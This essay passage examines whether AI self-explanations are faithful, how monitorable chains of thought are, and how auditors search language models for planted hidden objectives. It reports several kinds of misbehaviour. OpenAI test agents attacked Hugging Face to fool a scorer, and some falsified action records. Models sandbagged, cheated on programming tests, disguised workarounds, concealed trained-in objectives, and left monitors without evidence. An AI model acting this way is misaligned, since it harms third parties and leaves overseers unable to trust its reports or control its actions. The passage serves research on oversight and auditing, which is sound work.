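*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by another Anthropic group led by Jack Lindsey, compared a model's explanation of its arithmetic with the calculation itself. The group built a more readable stand-in for the network of Claude 3.5 Haiku and traced which parts of it influenced an answer. When the model added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the sum, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

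The schoolbook method correctly gives 95, but this model did not use it. It had presumably learned to describe addition from texts in which people explain it, and learned to do addition separately during training. The tracing is incomplete because the stand-in only approximates the real network, but the group's findings are hard to reconcile with carrying the 1.

### Predicting the next answer

Hint tests work only when the hint changes the model's answer. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, point out that this happens less often with better models, which leaves researchers with fewer cases to examine. They propose a test based on simulatability instead. If an explanation reports what a decision depended on, reading it should help someone predict the model's decisions in similar cases.

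One of their tasks is to judge from a short description whether a patient has heart disease. The test works like this:

1. The model judges one patient and explains its answer.
2. The researchers pick a second patient from the same data who differs from the first in at most two features, such as age.
3. Another language model, the predictor, sees both descriptions and the answer about the first patient, and predicts the answer about the second.
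4. The predictor then makes the prediction with the explanation in view.
5. The researchers compare both predictions with what the model actually answers about the second patient.

If A₀ is the share of correct predictions without explanations and A₁ the share with them, the Normalized Simulatability Gain is

NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀).

Suppose the predictor is right about 75 patients in 100 without explanations and 83 with them. The explanations add 8 correct predictions out of a possible 25, so NSG is 0.08/0.25, or 32 per cent. A score of 100 per cent means the explanations make every prediction right, zero means they don't help, and a negative score means they mislead. Dividing by the possible gain allows comparison between models that are easy to predict and models that are hard to predict, but it also magnifies the effect of chance. One extra correct prediction in 100 raises NSG by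 4 points when the predictor starts at 75, and by 10 points when it starts at 90.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs from seven datasets, and averaged the results over five predictors. Every model's explanations raised the predictors' average accuracy, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points, or an NSG of 11.0 to 36.5 per cent. The conclusion was the same when they used the models' chains of thought instead of the explanations written for users.

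NSG varied widely by topic. It was 42.8 per cent for predicting diabetes but only 6.0 per cent for dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. Larger Qwen 3 models scored higher than smaller ones, but the commercial models showed no clear trend with size.

Part of the shortfall arises because models sometimes answer the same question differently on different occasions, which makes them impossible to predict perfectly however well they explain themselves. Mayne and colleagues estimated that this inconsistency limited Qwen3-32B to an NSG of 77.8 per cent. It scored 35.6 per cent, so most of its shortfall had other causes.

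### A stranger's explanation

Any sensible explanation might help the predictor, whichever model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. Nisbett and Wilson had asked the same question about onlookers and tested it in much the same way.

| Model family | NSG with its own explanations | NSG with another family's explanations | Second figure as a share of the first |
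|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 92% |

Self-explanations were better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 points, even when the other model was stronger. The difference was statistically reliable each time. Mayne and colleagues conclude that a model has some knowledge of its own decisions that outsiders lack. The Gemma models don't write a chain of thought before answering, so their advantage can't come from rereading one.

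However, the last column shows that little of the benefit depends on a model's knowledge of itself, since another model's explanation provides about nine-tenths of it. The predictor therefore mostly learns how a model might sensibly reach that answer. The models may also reason alike because they learned from similar text, in which case one model's explanation could be roughly true of another.

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation "highly misleading" when all five predictors read it and get the next answer wrong. This happened in between 5.8 and 15.1 per cent of cases for the ten models listed in the paper. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped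 the men and the women, it swerved. Both decisions spared the women, a reason the explanation never mentioned. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

In the task of predicting people's incomes, misleading explanations were more common when the two people differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in sex, race or age. This suggests that the models mostly had trouble describing how they used relevant facts, even though the case above looks like a model hiding a bias.

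In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) applied the same test to the chains of thought of three small models and found a more serious weakness. When the model changed its answer on the second case, reading the chain of thought made the predictors 2 to 3 points less accurate. In one pair, two patients differed only in genetic risk of diabetes. The model's reasoning about the first patient dismissed genetic risk and stressed glucose, so all three predictors expected the same answer for the second patient, but the model gave the opposite one.

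The overall gain must therefore have come from cases in which the answer stayed the same. Cases in which the answer changed matter more to an overseer, because they show what it takes to change the decision. It would be useful to know whether the same is true of the largest models.

### Are these tests fair to language models?

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that existing tests of faithfulness are unsuitable for self-explanations. They mainly have in mind tests that alter the input, for example by deleting the words an explanation cites, and then check whether the answer changes. They give three reasons:

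- A language model may give different answers to the same question, so a changed answer may be chance.
- It may react to trivial changes, such as a missing comma, that have nothing to do with the reasons it gave.
- It may ignore the input and answer from what it learned in training. Some models still label a review positive or negative after researchers have removed every word that expresses an opinion. Mutilated text can also lead a model to refuse to answer.

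Herrewijnen and colleagues leave simulatability out of their discussion, and these objections apply only partly to NSG. The last one has little force because the second patient's record is real and in the same format as the first, with nothing deleted. The other two apply, but random or erratic answers make a model harder to predict with or without the explanation. Such answers can lower the score, but they can't easily produce the gains that Mayne and colleagues found. The objections therefore give more reason to distrust a low NSG than a high one.

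An explanation can score high on this test while misdescribing how the model works, because the test only measures whether the explanation predicts what the model does. For example, someone who believed that Claude 3.5 Haiku carries the 1 would correctly predict its answers to other sums, as long as it adds correctly. Accurate predictions may be enough for the loan applicant, who wants to know which facts would change the decision, but an engineer trying to repair the model also needs to know how it produces its answers.

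Herrewijnen and colleagues also doubt that faithful self-explanation is possible, because a language model produces its explanations by the same process as its answers, without access to information about that process. Three recent lines of research suggest that this is too strong:

- In *Looking Inward* (2025), Felix Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour in imaginary situations, and a second model to predict the first from examples of that behaviour. The first model predicted itself better.
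- Dillon Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained models to make choices, for instance between flats, using weights that the researchers had picked at random. When asked, the models could describe those weights with fair accuracy, and further training made the descriptions more accurate.
- Lindsey (2025) inserted the internal pattern for a concept into a model while it was running and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time.

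The second study is the most relevant to explanation because the researchers knew the true reasons for the choices and could compare the reports with them. The ability was unreliable in the third study, where even that model failed about four times in five. Language models seem to have some access to their own workings, but much less than their fluent explanations suggest.

Herrewijnen and colleagues would rather people treat a self-explanation as an argument to assess on its merits. A doctor could ask a model for the evidence for and against a diagnosis and then decide for herself. This is sensible if she can check the evidence. They accept that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. A good argument that played no part in a bank's decision would not help a loan applicant who wants to know why the bank refused her.

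### Faithful and monitorable are different

An organisation that runs thousands of AI agents can't have people read every chain of thought, so it uses a monitor, usually another language model, to look for signs of a particular behaviour. Monitorability is how reliably the monitor detects that behaviour. A chain of thought can be monitorable without being faithful, and vice versa.

Suppose the bank's model uses applicants' postcodes. If its chain of thought refers to "delivery zone 4", the explanation may be perfectly faithful, but a monitor without information about the zones will miss the use of postcodes. If the model instead writes "the applicant seems careless" whenever it uses a postcode, the statement is false, but a monitor that has learned the pattern could detect the use of postcodes every time.

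*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents two experiments in which the evidence diverges in this way. In the first, DeepSeek-14B, a reasoning model whose internal workings researchers can inspect, looked for security flaws in computer code. Li and colleagues found a pattern in its internal activity that accompanied the step "identify the vulnerability", and removed that pattern while the model was running. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they removed random patterns. This is modest evidence that the written step also helped produce the model's answer.

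Monitoring still failed. A jury of three OpenAI models graded each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect, with access to the code, the chain of thought, the answer and a reference solution. It matched the human grade 42 per cent of the time, while calling every analysis correct would have scored 53 per cent. In one case the jury wasn't good enough to catch a mistake that was plainly visible in the chain of thought. DeepSeek-14B had claimed that a hidden null character would cause the program to overflow its memory, but the function that measures the text and the functions that copy it all stop at that same character, so the space is sufficient.

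In the second experiment, the same model answered factual questions, some of which came with a false claim that an expert favoured a particular wrong answer. A monitor correctly sorted all 22 test cases into those where the model had switched to the expert's answer and those where it hadn't. The final answers alone were enough to do this, so the result is little evidence about the chain of thought. Most of the chains (73 per cent) mentioned the expert. Li and colleagues tried seven ways of locating the expert's influence inside the network and failed, so they couldn't check whether those mentions were accurate, and the chains could be either faithful or unfaithful.

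If a monitor misses something, the chain of thought may still be good, in which case making it longer or more explicit would waste effort. Li and colleagues want anyone who makes a claim about oversight to state which property they mean. They also want them to state which links between the model's calculation, its text and the monitor's verdict they have tested and which they have assumed.

### GPT-6 Astra

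On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and announced in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model was less monitorable than the previous one, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests under ordinary conditions, where nobody encouraged Astra to hide anything. A monitor answered questions about Astra's behaviour, such as whether a hint had influenced an answer. The score is essentially the share of cases with the behaviour that the monitor catches, multiplied by the share of cases without it that the monitor clears, so a monitor that catches 90 per cent and clears 80 per cent scores 0.72.

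A monitor given only the chain of thought performed worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most chain lengths. This was mostly because Astra writes shorter chains of thought, some empty or nearly so, which often leave out the evidence a monitor needs. The gap narrowed when Astra wrote more. Astra also often described its workarounds on coding tasks that could not be completed honestly as ordinary reorganisation of the code, while GPT-5.6 Sol more openly called them ways around the restriction.

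In a test with health questions, a patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought, even when long, gave what looked like an independent medical reason. Turpin and colleagues saw the same thing in 2023, so planted cues still work on the newest models. However, Astra's final answers cited the patient's opinion more often than its predecessor's did. A monitor that saw only actions and final answers did better overall on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol, while one that saw everything generally did worse.

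OpenAI also turned off Astra's chain of thought and found that it could complete far more tasks this way than earlier models could. OpenAI doesn't plan to offer this setting to users. But the main reason for expecting a chain of thought to be faithful was that long calculations have to pass through the text, and that reason weakens as models become able to work out more between one token and the next.

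OpenAI released Astra because its tests found that the model respects safety restrictions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol does. OpenAI also wrote that if monitorability keeps falling at this rate, it would soon be much less confident that its current systems can detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

According to Davies and Bearman, the other leading developers report milder versions of the same trend. Google DeepMind described monitoring Gemini 4 Argon as "more challenging compared to past models", though it found the chain of thought legible and informative. Anthropic has raised concerns about its most powerful models, and its automated audits consistently find some unfaithful reasoning, although the scores are improving.

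### Does shorter reasoning hide more?

Long chains of thought are slow and expensive, so developers have reason to shorten them. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested whether shortening them makes them less useful for oversight. They trained three open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on maths problems, using three methods that favoured brevity. The first cut off answers at a fixed length, the second set a target length in each prompt, and the third rewarded correct answers for being shorter than the model's other attempts at the same problem.

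NSG fell in 11 of the 15 resulting set-ups, mainly because the models had become less consistent, not because information was missing. This inconsistency made their explanations a poorer guide to what they would do next. Before training, for example, Olmo3-7B classified patients as diabetic whenever their glucose reading was in the diabetic range, and almost never otherwise, and its chain of thought named glucose as the deciding factor. After one version of the training, its chain of thought still named glucose, but the model classified about a quarter of patients with normal readings as diabetic. On that dataset, NSG fell from 76.7 to 11.8 per cent.

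This shows that NSG measures both how well an explanation describes a model's rule and how reliably the model follows that rule. An overseer needs both, but problems with each have different remedies. Some training runs avoided the problem, including one that shortened Qwen3-8B's chains of thought by 65 per cent and slightly raised its NSG.

Monitorability declined less. A monitor could still tell when the models adjusted their answers to please a user, even from chains of thought up to 70 per cent shorter. It did worse on medical questions with a misleading cue, such as a remark that most colleagues favour a certain diagnosis. Under the tightest limit, the monitor's score for the model Qwen3-4B fell from 0.87 to 0.62. Some chains of thought stopped mentioning the cue, while others mentioned it only to confirm a conclusion that the model presented as its own.

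The more the training had shortened a model's usual chain of thought, the larger the drop was, regardless of the chain's final length. These were small models doing short tasks, so the results may not explain what happened to Astra. But they suggest that developers can save some of the cost without losing much oversight. Training that penalises certain content in a chain of thought can also make it less informative, because the model may learn to leave that content out.

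### What developers would have to disclose

Most of what outsiders know about these trends comes from the developers' own tests. Davies and Bearman propose that developers regularly disclose five things about each new model:

- whether qualified outsiders can read its raw chains of thought and check the relevant features of its design
- how easily a person can follow the text
- how it scores on a set of faithfulness tests that covers rationalisation, scaffolding and hidden coding
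- what share of harmful behaviour escapes the monitor
- how much better the monitor does with the chain of thought than with the actions alone

An audit of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind found that all three fully report the last of the five items and only partly report the other four. The companies also define and measure these properties differently, so a reader can't use the published scores to rank their models.

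Developers may show outsiders only a summary of the chain of thought. Li and colleagues point out that summarising can remove the hesitation and self-correction that a monitor needs, or make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. A model's design also affects how much of its reasoning a monitor can read, because some research models do part of their reasoning in internal states without writing it down. Press reports have claimed that Astra's design allows more of this, but OpenAI has not clearly confirmed it.

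One measure of this is "opaque serial depth", the length of the longest calculation a model can perform without any readable intermediate step. Jonah Brown-Cohen, David Lindner and Rohin Shah wrote about it in March 2026. Davies and Bearman write that Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, have since called on developers to report it with outside verification. Shah and Anca Dragan think developers should have to show that a move away from written reasoning has not made a model harder to monitor.

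Disclosure doesn't oblige a developer to act on the results. OpenAI disclosed Astra's decline, drew considerable criticism and released the model anyway. Davies and Bearman take this as a sign that concern for reputation may not be enough. But without the report, outsiders would have had little chance of noticing the decline.

Outsiders could also do the checking themselves. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that independent evaluators work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's, and publish detailed reports at least every three months. The company could remove sensitive information but not unfavourable findings. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting such evaluators. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tried the arrangement at Anthropic in March 2026. One METR staff member spent three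 weeks attacking part of the company's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several weaknesses that nobody at Anthropic had known about.

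## What an explanation can show about alignment

The reasons for a system's past decisions are not enough to show whether it is aligned, because alignment also covers what the system would do in situations it has not yet faced. But a loan applicant who wants to contest a refusal has most of what she needs once she learns the true reason for it.

Suppose the robot vacuum cleaner from the earlier example has its container locked. It heads for the hall, and its app displays a faithful explanation: "The hall had more dirt than any other room." A robot built to keep the floor clean would have made the same trip for the same reason. An explanation of the trip can be complete without mentioning what either robot would do if the container were open.

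Reading more explanations helps, but slowly. Suppose an overseer reads faithful explanations of 3,000 decisions, sampled at random from a system's ordinary work, and finds nothing wrong. If the system acted for a bad reason once in every 1,000 decisions, she would still find no bad reasons in a sample this size about 5 per cent of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰). She can therefore be fairly confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000. But a system that makes a million decisions a day could still make hundreds of bad ones daily, and she has learned nothing about situations outside its ordinary work.

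The message about the hall also fits both aims, a clean floor and collecting as much dirt as possible. An engineer can find out which aim the robot has by reading the line in its program that states the objective. A language model has no such line, and several different aims could have produced the behaviour that its training rewarded. Armstrong and Mindermann found the same problem in inferring people's preferences from their choices, but here a person is trying to infer the machine's aims.

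*The Alignment Auditor* (2025) therefore proposes inferring a probability for each of many possible objectives, then narrowing the range with successive rounds of evidence. The method also checks whether an inferred objective is fragile or rests on a shortcut. If the range is still wide at the end, the auditor at least knows that the evidence hasn't settled the question. Evidence can narrow the range only where the candidate objectives predict different behavior. A thousand trips with the container locked would leave "clean floor" and "most dirt" exactly as probable as before.

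### When a benign explanation is easy to fake

So far the explanations have been honest. A system with something to hide would offer the same benign account as an aligned one, and so might a system that had merely learned which accounts people approve of. How much a benign explanation should reassure anyone then depends on how often a misaligned system would give one. By Bayes' rule,

P(M | benign) = P(benign | M) · P(M) / [P(benign | M) · P(M) + P(benign | A) · P(A)],

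where M means that the system is misaligned and A that it is aligned.

Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 systems (5 per cent) are misaligned, and that aligned systems, which sometimes word things badly, give a benign explanation 95 per cent of the time. About 903 of the 950 aligned systems then give benign explanations. If misaligned systems do so 90 per cent of the time, they add another 45, and the probability that a system giving a benign explanation is misaligned is 45 in 948, or 4.7 per cent. If misaligned systems do so only 10 per cent of the time, that probability is 5 in 908, or about 0.6 per cent.

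| How often a misaligned system gives a benign explanation | Probability of misalignment after a benign explanation | After a worrying explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.7% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 49% |

In the first row the overseer has learned almost nothing, however detailed and sensible the explanation was. She can't make up for this by asking again. Ten benign answers would bring the probability down to about 3 per cent if each were an independent test, but a system that hides its aim once will probably hide it every time.

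The figures are invented, but experiments show that training can move a model from one row towards the other. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained language models to have hidden behaviours, such as a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. At first, the models' answers often disclosed the behaviour when they were asked about it. The researchers then collected the prompts that had led to these disclosures and trained the models to answer them without revealing the behaviour. Disclosures became much rarer, but the behaviours remained.

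*Spilling the Beans* (2025) describes training a model to report its own objectives, to help auditors who can't inspect its internal workings. If that training carries over to objectives that nobody deliberately trained into the model, a smaller share of misaligned systems would give benign accounts of their objectives. A developer who relies on it has to be sure that no later training has taught the model to withhold its objectives again.

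### Searching for a planted objective

Auditors can also look for evidence other than a model's account of itself. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues tested how well people do this. They used a reward model with exploitable flaws to train a language model to exploit such flaws for higher reward, and they also trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams that did not know the objective then investigated the model with interpretability and prompting tools, and three found it.

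That result is encouraging, though four teams and one model are a small sample. Sheshadri and colleagues also point out that researchers can't rerun such a game with people who have learned the answer. Auditors did worse in another game, by Jordan Taylor and colleagues. Those who could only send prompts and read the replies couldn't identify the models that were sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on tests.

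AuditBench replaces the human teams with an AI agent, so the researchers can repeat the search as often as they like. It contains 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Each behaviour appears in four versions, because the researchers combined two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to confess. The agent, built on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, chats with a model, uses one extra tool and then makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeds if any guess is right.

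| Extra tool | Share of audits that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None, only ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Many automatically written texts for the model to continue, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Many prompts that make the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Many openings that the model has to continue as its own answer | 51.6% |
| Changing the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

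The three best tools get the model to write something other than an ordinary answer, and its training against confessions may not have covered that kind of text. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everybody else normally. Chat alone rarely exposed this. When the auditor had the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model wrote users who said they worked at Anthropic. The auditor then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

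Tools that examine a model's internal workings did less well. On the easiest models to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models with the stronger training against confessions, they lowered it by 3 to 4 points. The attempt to make models more honest led them to confess to faults they did not have, which wasted the auditor's time.

An auditor can fail to follow up even a good lead. One of the models cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that worked only for the test cases. A tool that splits a model's internal activity into labelled features found a feature about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The auditor still asked general questions about puzzles and never checked for cheating on tests. Guo and colleagues saw much the same in their own audit.

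Bayes' rule also gives a rough idea of how much a failed search lowers the probability of misalignment. Suppose an audit catches 58 per cent of misaligned systems, the best tool's rate in AuditBench, and never flags an aligned one. If it finds nothing, a prior of 5 per cent falls to 2.2 per cent. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate across all tools was 22 per cent, and at that rate the prior falls only to 3.9 per cent. Either result is better evidence of alignment than a benign explanation that is easy to fake, but neither would justify much confidence on its own.

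Real systems could be easier or harder to audit than these. Stronger auditors than Haiku 4.5 would probably make better use of the tools, but Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour with a short, narrow round of training, which may leave clearer traces than an aim that develops gradually.

Researchers have also checked whether features they find inside a model drive its behaviour. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) tested this by planting three objectives in each of two models, for example promoting an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse. The researchers compared each model's internal activity with that of a panel of other models, then searched the activity that the shared features could not account for. The features they found there were, on average, 5 to 22 times as active when the planted objective was at work as when it was not. Suppressing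 them removed the planted behaviour completely.

That is stronger evidence than a model's own words, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and saw the effect disappear. But they trained a separate detector for each objective, on text that already showed that objective. An auditor who doesn't know what to look for would not have that text. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) raises a related problem with earlier audits, which usually test for values chosen in advance or search for one known objective. Training may instead give a model a mixture of objectives. One list in the paper includes clearer practical advice, longer answers and greater permissiveness about illegal or unethical acts.

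### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had planted an objective this time, so investigators had no known answer to check their conclusions against. OpenAI let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research work at its offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' unedited chains of thought and on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged. "Motive" here means the aim that best explains what the agents wrote and did.

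Each agent had to break into a test program in a specified way and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proved it had got in. An outsider might guess that the agents attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be after information about how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it. Several things pointed that way:

- The agents had already worked out how to generate the flag for any task, so stolen flags would have gained them little.
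- They wrote that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag in the wrong way.
- Many had concluded that their own task was impossible, which left them little use for an honest solution.
- The attack grew out of projects that the agents had already set up to fool the scorer. METR could follow this by matching messages to the agents that wrote and read them.

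As far as METR could tell, the scorer made no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had generated. An investigator who knew only the real scoring rules would therefore have struggled to understand the attack. The agents' reasoning showed the mistaken belief behind it, which is a good reason to keep such reasoning readable.

It is less clear why individual agents joined in. Their reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as outside their task. One wrote "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". According to METR, the agents expected the group's research to be useful and were also generally inclined to help their "peers". Some gave up their own chance of passing to run an experiment for the others, but several of these had concluded that their own score was already lost, so their apparent altruism involved little sacrifice. Another agent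 weighed the risk to its own task and withdrew from a similar experiment. An OpenAI researcher suggested that training may also have taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, but METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover that question.

METR's trust in the transcripts depended on whether the agents had faked them. At least a fifth of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their records. In the reasoning METR saw, the aim was always to trick the scorer, not people. About 7 per cent had falsified the record of some action, in small tests that were easy to spot. But the agents did not seem interested in falsifying their chains of thought. METR isn't sure why, but suggests the reason may be that OpenAI tries to avoid training on them. If so, the reasoning was useful evidence partly because nobody had rewarded the models for making it look good.

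METR says it is less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can investigate by hand. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as about 5 per cent of the attackers. These agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. One summary did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. METR noticed no lies in the analysis but could not rule them out.

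The other 95 per cent or so of the attackers ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had locked away after the incident, so the investigators could not change the task, rerun the model and check whether it behaved as their account of its motive predicted. The agreed scope also excluded whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. METR could give a fairly convincing explanation of one episode without answering any of these questions, which are largely about alignment.

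### Would looking inside settle it?

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that people need to understand how AI models work internally. One of his examples is jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Developers can currently discover a jailbreak only by trying it. If they could look inside the model, he writes, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically and find out what dangerous knowledge the model has. He adds that opacity keeps AI out of many high-stakes jobs, because nobody can fully limit a system's behaviour and a few mistakes could do great harm.

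The argument for looking inside a model to assess its alignment is that a deceptive system could say whatever people want to hear but would have much more trouble faking its internal processes. In the Bayes example, evidence from inside the model should belong in the second row of the table.

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, used to find this convincing. Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, now argues that people who reason this way hold tests of behaviour to a standard that interpretability can't meet either. The tools for reading a network have errors of their own, and networks store many concepts in overlapping patterns that are hard to separate. It is also very hard to prove a negative. Someone who finds no sign of deception may just have missed it, and Nanda asks whether she would need to understand 90 per cent of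 the model, or 99, or 99.99. (He first presented the post as a reply to the claim that interpretability is the only reliable path, then corrected himself because Amodei's essay does not go that far.)

A reader of the post suggested that if people understood 99.9 per cent of a model, they could avoid the last problem by running only that part and leaving out anything hidden in the rest. Another reader replied that no existing explanation accounts for more than 20 to 50 per cent of even the tiny parts of a model that it covers. Nanda also doubted that a part people think they understand is safe, because its exact numbers can carry information they have overlooked.

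A stronger objection is that experiments with planted objectives make behavioural tests look more reliable than they are. Companies put far more effort into making a product sound friendly than researchers put into a test model, so a real product's words may be a much worse guide to its aims, while its internal workings remain informative. Nanda agreed with this in principle. AuditBench, which appeared the following year, gives limited support to Nanda's position, because the tools that used the models' internal workings were not the most effective. But those tools also lost their value on the models trained more strongly against confessing, so the experiment doesn't show that internal evidence withstands such training better.

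Nanda recommends combining many imperfect checks. Besides interpretability, he suggests having another model read the chain of thought, asking many copies of a model the same question and looking for inconsistencies, and setting up situations that tempt a model to reveal a bad aim. How much this helps depends on whether the checks miss the same systems. If one check misses 40 per cent of misaligned systems and another misses 50 per cent, both miss only 20 per cent when their failures are independent. But if every system that gets past the first also gets past the second, the pair still misses 40 per cent. Even a weaker check on internal activity is therefore worth having if it catches systems that the other checks miss.

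In 2025 he thought that reading the chain of thought was an easier way to make progress than interpretability. That advice looks weaker now because OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. The first comment under his post warned that the systems most in need of monitoring might reason in ways that people can't read.

Later that year, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) described how Nanda's team had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer models and moved to work it could test on current ones. Nanda cited Anthropic's work on Claude models that can tell when they are being tested, where a simple adjustment to the model's internal activity had worked better than more complex methods. This use of interpretability is modest, but it bears directly on alignment because a model that recognises a test may behave well only during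 the test.

### Aligned with what?

All of this assumes that "aligned" is defined clearly enough to assess. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, disputes that because people's values vary, conflict and change over time, and AI systems may help to change them. If anyone can decide after a bad outcome what the intention was, almost any harm will count as misalignment. He compares this with the law of negligence, which judges an action by what was knowable at the time. His example is an AI system that invents a useful technique in 2000, as its users wish. If the technique contributes to serious harm decades later, it would be odd to conclude that the system had been misaligned all along.

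This is a good reason to state the standard before judging the system, but some judgements are still possible. The instructions for OpenAI's hacking tasks allowed only one way of obtaining the flag, and the agents' reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as out of bounds. By those instructions, the agents were misaligned whatever harm resulted. Großmann accepts that people can specify narrow targets like this one, but doubts that they can specify "human values" in general. An overseer who asks whether a system is aligned with human values may indeed be asking a question too indefinite for an explanation to answer.

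Großmann next cites a result by Ayushi Agarwal that no finite set of observations can, in general, certify that a system meets such a standard over an unlimited range of inputs. An explanation is one more observation, so it can't certify this either. Großmann acknowledges that such results describe the worst case and do not cover every restricted system. They also don't rule out evidence that makes misalignment less probable, which is all the Bayes example requires.

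Other researchers have proposed a stronger guarantee that combines a model of the world, a formal statement of what counts as safe and a program that verifies one against the other. Großmann replies that this guarantee would hold only if the world model and the statement were right, and the vacuum cleaner's designer got both wrong.

He also argues that a group of aligned systems can behave badly together. In one study he cites, organisations made up of several AI agents achieved business goals more effectively than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria, although their models had been trained to follow the same written principles. The study doesn't show that each agent was aligned, but it suggests a limit on explaining decisions one at a time. Each agent can give a true and harmless reason for carrying out a small assignment from another agent without mentioning what the group is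 doing. At OpenAI, METR had to trace messages among hundreds of agents to find out what the group was doing.
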